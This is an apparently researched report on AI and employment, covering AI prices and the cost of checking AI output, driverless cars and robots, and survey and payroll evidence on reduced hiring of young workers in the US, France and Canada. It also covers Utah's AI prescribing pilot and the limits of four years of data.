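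The price fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold a year for games. The fall also slows with time, from about 75-fold a year when AI first reaches a score to about 5-fold a year two years later. Some of today's low prices may depend on investors covering AI companies' losses.

Buyers often spend the savings on better models and more use. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) cites data from a panel of businesses whose use of AI grew 11.1-fold while their spending grew 4.7-fold. The best models also remain too expensive for some work. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At that price, a thousand words cost about five cents, but while working, an agent may generate many times more text than it delivers. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on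 GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) says the model is already not worth its price for many tasks.

When an AI model often fails, each success can cost far more than each attempt. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test of office work in which the earlier Claude Fable 5 cost over $31 per task and fully solved 3% of the tasks. That comes to more than $1,000 for each task it fully solved.

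The cost to an employer also includes checking. Let a be the cost of an AI attempt, c the cost of having a person check it, p the chance that it succeeds, and W the cost of having a person do the whole job. If the person starts again whenever the AI fails, the expected cost is:

a + c + (1 − p)W

The AI attempt saves money only if p is greater than (a + c)/W.

According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects in the index represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. An average project therefore takes about 25 hours and costs about $600, or $24 an hour. The index does not report what an AI attempt costs or what checking it costs, so this estimate assumes that an attempt costs $31, as in the office test, and that a freelancer takes two hours to check it.

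| Case | AI attempt | Checking | Person redoing failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person only | $0 | $0 | $0 | $600 |
| AI succeeds 15.8% of the time | $31 | $48 | $505 | $584 |
| The same, but AI is free | $0 | $48 | $505 | $553 |
| AI succeeds 60% of the time | $31 | $48 | $240 | $319 |
| AI succeeds 90% of the time | $31 | $48 | $60 | $139 |
| AI always succeeds, no checking | $31 | $0 | $0 | $31 |

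With these numbers, AI has to succeed at least 13% of the time to be worth trying, so at 15.8% it barely saves money. Reliability is a much bigger obstacle than price for work like this, since making AI free would save only another $31, while raising its success rate to 90% would save $445.

The example assumes that the freelancer notices every failure. This is optimistic, because The Decoder reports that stronger models' failures are harder to spot, since they involve missing subtle details. The example also assumes that a failed attempt is worthless, which is too pessimistic, because a flawed draft can save time. A sensible client would give AI only the kinds of project it usually does well, so AI could take over some freelance work completely even if its average success rate stayed low.

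In the last row, a freelancer competing with AI could charge at most $31 for 25 hours of work, or $1.24 an hour. If prices fell 13-fold again over another year, that limit would drop to about 10 cents an hour, far below the cost of living in any rich country. This kind of work would therefore easily meet the condition on earnings once AI no longer needed a person to check its output.

Software is closer to this point because computers can do much of the checking. In the MirrorCode test, AI must rebuild existing programs without seeing their source code. The June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes one of the largest tasks, on which AI worked for 19 days without human help at a cost of $2,600. The hardest programs would take an engineer weeks to months. The best model solved 56% of the tasks, so even if a task that size took two attempts on average, it would cost $5,200,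 enough to pay an engineer for 52 hours at $100 an hour.

### Driving and other physical work

Driverless cars are the clearest case of AI doing physical work without a person. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo, a sister company of Google, was giving more than half a million rides a week. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

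Waymo's cars are therefore reliable enough to replace a driver on the streets where they operate, but they can't yet drive everywhere that people can. On November 11, California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. According to Carscoops, it had also issued two safety recalls by the end of the month, one of which had no fix yet.

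A car that sometimes needs a person at the wheel doesn't eliminate the driver's job, just as an early tractor replaced few of a corn farmer's horses. Waymo avoids this problem by limiting where its cars go, so it can replace the driver completely on some trips while people keep driving on others. Displacement is therefore likely to be partial at first, with people driving a smaller share of trips as the cars become able to handle more roads.

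General-purpose robots have much further to go. In October 2025, 1X began selling its household robot NEO for $20,000 and planned to have human operators remotely guide it through chores it had not learned. A month later, the robot maker Figure reported that its humanoid robots had worked for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW factory, loading sheet-metal parts for welding. The work was useful, but it was a single repeated task of the kind that ordinary factory robots have done for decades. Robots have probably improved since, but to replace a plumber or a nurse they would need to handle a far wider range of objects and places.

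Even a capable robot would spread more slowly than a new AI model. Manufacturers have to build each robot and car, while a developer can offer a new model to all its customers on the day of release. The main physical limit on AI models is the supply of chips, and that is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in computing capacity for running AI agents at 4.6-fold in a year.

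## Jobs and firms exposed to AI, 2022 to 2026

By mid-2026, AI had not visibly reduced total employment in the United States, France or Canada. But American and French employers were hiring far fewer young people into occupations where AI can do or assist with many of the tasks. AI probably caused some of this decline, though researchers disagree about how much. No occupation with good data was close to total displacement.

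### Young workers in the United States

The most detailed American figures come from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used them in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks were to AI, and measured changes from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

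Total employment at these firms grew about 6% by June 2026, and about 4% in the most exposed group. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. The gap between them is:

1 − 0.89/1.10 = 0.19

Young workers' employment in exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier the gap was 15%. More experienced workers had no comparable gap.

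This loss is too small to show up in total employment. About 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 were in the two most exposed groups, and workers of that age made up less than a tenth of the sample. An 11% fall in young workers' jobs in those groups therefore removed at most about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample (0.57 × 0.11 × 0.10).

Employers mostly made the change by hiring less. Young people in exposed occupations did not lose or leave their jobs more often than before. Base pay, which excludes bonuses and shares, hardly changed.

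The best evidence that AI was involved comes from data on how people use Claude. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly have Claude do tasks for them. It did not fall in the same way in occupations where people mainly use Claude to help with their own work, and employment among workers in their forties grew slightly faster there.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

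American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Google economists blamed the higher rates for the fall in young workers' employment, according to Fortune (2026). To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed. They found a gap of 18 percentage points for young workers, both before and after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates.

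The test could miss the effect of higher interest rates on office work, because the sensitivities it uses date from before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that produce goods. But the gap kept widening after rates started to fall, which is harder to explain by higher rates.

Over-hiring during the pandemic accounts for some of the relative fall in young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. Their employment in these occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier gain and returned the exposed occupations to roughly their 2018 and 2019 position by November 2022. The remaining 17 points came later. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations leaves the gap about the same.

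Education is a stronger rival explanation. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the gap from 18 points to 9. The pandemic may have left recent graduates with weaker skills. Alternatively, AI may be best at the kind of work people learn through formal education, in which case the comparison removes part of AI's effect. The data cannot separate these possibilities.

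The size of the gap also depends on which employers are in the sample. In a national survey, young workers' employment grew 2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in the ADP data was 13 points over the same period. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services, but differ for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs for young people growing much faster than other jobs.

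Young people whom ADP's clients did not hire may therefore have found office work in hospitals, schools or government, much as girls who would have become telephone operators became typists elsewhere. A change in the survey's weighting could also explain some of the difference.

Comparing jobs within the same employer also gives a lower figure. ProMarket, an economics publication, describes research that found a relative fall of 5.5% by the first half of 2025 for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. This method excludes the effect of company-wide hiring freezes. Excluding them is useful if interest rates caused the freezes, but understates AI's effect if AI did. The 19% gap is real among ADP's clients, but it probably overstates AI's effect on young workers nationally.

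### France and Canada

France's central bank and the business school HEC counted hires instead of jobs in more than 1,500 occupations. Since November 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 have fallen 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Hiring in the most exposed occupations is therefore about 22% lower than if it had fallen only as much as in the least exposed. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent hires of young people a year.

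Total employment in France changed much less. In *Generative AI*, the central bank's account of the research, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that fewer contracts were also ending. Firms that used AI intensively had about the same employment trend as other firms.

A large fall in hiring can leave the number of workers unchanged if fewer people leave. Suppose a firm hires 100 young people a year and a quarter of its young staff leave each year. Their number settles at 100/0.25, or 400. The table shows what happens if hiring falls by 22%:

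| | Hired per year | Share leaving per year | Young staff in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 25% | 400 |
| Less hiring, same share leaving | 78 | 25% | 312 |
| Less hiring, fewer leaving | 78 | 19.5% | 400 |

In the last row, the firm has as many young workers as before, but 22 fewer newcomers get in each year.

In Canada the evidence for an effect is weaker. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. This is compatible with the American results, which also show growth overall. Another study by the agency found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics reported that youth hiring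 had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

Royer and Tapp (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, found that Canada's job market for young people had got much worse since early 2023, especially for teenagers, whose unemployment rate passed 20% by mid-2026. Teenagers seldom do the office jobs that AI affects most, so AI can hardly explain much of the decline. A general slump also makes AI's effect harder to detect, because hiring falls even in the occupations that researchers use for comparison.

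The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble finding work in occupations highly exposed to AI, while people who already had jobs in those occupations lost or left them about as often as anyone else. But the bank measured the change from 2019, so some of it may predate ChatGPT.

According to the Swedish study *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (Örebro University, 2026), a weaker economy caused most of the fall in job advertisements, but in fields related to AI, younger people fared worse while employment of older workers rose.

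### Customer service and programming

AI has taken over some customer service tasks and writes most of the code at some AI companies. In both occupations, newcomers have lost much more than experienced workers.

AI can answer many of the routine questions that customer service representatives used to handle, leaving them the unusual or difficult ones. SIEPR, a policy research institute at Stanford, found in ADP's data that employment of young representatives has fallen since 2022, while that of older ones has held steady or grown. In the occupations that Brynjolfsson and colleagues examined, pay has changed much less than employment. Customer service has therefore lost tasks and openings for newcomers, but experienced workers have mostly kept their jobs and pay.

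Programming has lost more of its original work, and employment in the industry has started to fall too. The French statistics institute Insee (2026) reports a downturn over the previous two years in France and the United States, mainly among young entrants. In Canada, jobs that involve a lot of programming grew about as fast as other jobs up to 2025, but workers aged 30 to 49 got most of the new ones, and the number of programmers under 30 stagnated.

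For a while, average pay rose somewhat faster for employed young American software developers than for older ones. This may only be because firms cut back most on hiring the lowest-paid beginners, which raises the average pay of those who remain.

Translators and illustrators could be closer to total displacement, but many are freelancers, and the ADP data cover only full-time employees. A freelance translator who loses half their clients or has to halve their rates does not appear in those figures. Pay in these trades could fall long before workers leave them, as it did for hand-loom weavers.

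### Wide use, limited results

Most firms that use AI have not yet changed much about how they work. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reported in December 2026 that a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to a Census Bureau survey. The pollster Gallup surveyed employees for *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), and the consulting firm McKinsey asked companies about profits for *The state of AI in 2026*. In France, Genre and Parpais (2026) report on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms from February to April 2026.

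| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| American businesses that use AI | 25% |
| American computing and publishing firms that use AI | over 60% |
| American employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| American employees who use AI at work daily | 16% |
| Companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit | 37%, unchanged |
| French firms with 20 or more employees that use generative AI | 67% |
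| French users of generative AI that have already seen productivity gains | 31% |

The French figure for AI use is higher than the American one partly because it leaves out the smallest firms and includes firms that are only experimenting with AI. Multiplying the last two rows shows that only about a fifth of the French firms had seen productivity gains. The French firms used AI mainly in support functions, such as administration. In Signal49's *AI on the Horizon*, almost 90% of Canadian firms that had adopted AI reported no change in employment.

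The effects have been small partly because staff still have to spend time catching AI's mistakes. Tasks within a firm also depend on one another, so the firm may have to change how it assigns, approves and bills for work before faster drafting saves much money. Similar interdependence slowed AT&T's conversion to dial telephones. Genre and Parpais conclude that French firms' main problem is now organising work so that AI brings lasting improvements, rather than adopting it.

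Speeding up one stage of a job can also create a queue at the next. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half used it every day. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages, such as testing and checking.

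These are scientists' own estimates, in a study by companies that sell AI. Even so, scientists who run experiments are in a similar position to weavers before the power loom, because AI has made ideas easier to produce but most laboratory work still needs people.

### Rules that require a person

The law can keep a task with a person after AI is able to do it. Doctors' power to prescribe medicines is an example, but Utah has begun to relax it. On 5 October 2026 the state began a pilot in which AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes for acne without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* describes how the doctor's part shrinks:

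| Patients | What the doctor does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the AI's decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

In the first stage, each patient needs some of a doctor's time, and the doctor can stop a mistake before the patient gets the medicine. In the second stage, the doctor still looks at every case, but patients no longer have to wait.

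In the third stage, treating more patients may take no more of the doctor's time. Suppose each review takes three minutes and the AI treats 1,000 patients a week. Reviewing every case would take 50 hours, but reviewing a sample of 40 takes two hours. If the sample stays at 40, the review would still take two hours with 10,000 patients a week. A law requiring human review can therefore remain in force while supporting hardly any jobs.

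Railway firemen kept their jobs on diesel locomotives for decades because employers had to negotiate or litigate every reduction. The Utah pilot's rules already include the reductions, and a company could reach the last stage after only 500 patients.

The pilot covers only a small part of medicine, though. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and regulators could tighten the rules if it makes serious mistakes. But acne was not the first exception, because Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. Whether such rules protect doctors' jobs will depend more on how much of a doctor's time they require per patient than on whether they mention a doctor.

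### Whether cheaper work has created jobs

There is little sign so far that AI has added jobs by making products cheaper and raising sales.

Insee reports that the programming industry's value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other firms, has been rising in France and the United States while employment has started to fall. Demand for software has therefore held up, but firms have met it with fewer people. These figures do not show how much of the extra output came from AI. AI's contribution is clearer at Anthropic, where it writes nearly all the code.

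In science, by contrast, AI has left people with more work, because there are more hypotheses to test and scientists still do much of the testing themselves. Whether laboratories hire more staff depends on their budgets, which the survey did not cover.

Prices may limit the effect in other industries. Genre and Parpais found that French firms expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years, and did not expect to lower their selling prices significantly. The employment formula shows why this matters. Suppose AI saves 10% of the labour per unit in a firm where labour makes up 60% of cost, and the elasticity of demand is 2. If the firm passes on the whole saving, its price falls by 6% and employment changes to:

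0.90 × 0.94⁻² = 1.02

That is a gain of about 2%. If the firm keeps its price the same, sales do not rise and employment falls by the full 10%. Firms could use AI to improve quality, which might attract customers without a price cut. Competition may also force them to lower prices more than they expect.

In another survey, reported by Banque de France (2026), euro area manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth, while construction and trade showed no clear pattern. But growing firms have more money to spend on AI, so the link does not show that AI creates the jobs. A growing firm can also expect to hire more people overall while needing fewer for each unit it sells.

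### How much four years of data can show

The studies cover less than four years after ChatGPT's release, which is short compared with past transitions. AT&T, for example, took 59 years to convert all its local exchanges to dial service. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), an analysis by the French Treasury (DG Trésor), concludes that researchers cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because firms still make limited use of it and too little time has passed. The ADP data end in June 2026, and AI has improved considerably since then.

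Hiring of young people is worth watching because it can change before total employment does. Similarly, American breeders bred fewer colts years before farmers gave up their working horses. But employers also stop hiring in ordinary recessions and start again afterwards, so a fall in hiring is a much weaker sign of permanent displacement than the collapse in breeding was.

If displacement is going further, the gap should eventually reach experienced workers. A gap among people in their late twenties would not be enough evidence of this, because someone who was 22 in November 2022 is 26 by late 2026. If employers did not hire some newcomers then, the next age group will have fewer workers now, even if no experienced worker has lost a job.

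More dismissals and resignations in exposed occupations would be a clearer sign of displacement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite some evidence of higher layoff rates among exposed graduates in California. In the ADP data, however, the share of workers leaving their jobs had fallen since 2022 at every age, in both exposed and unexposed occupations.
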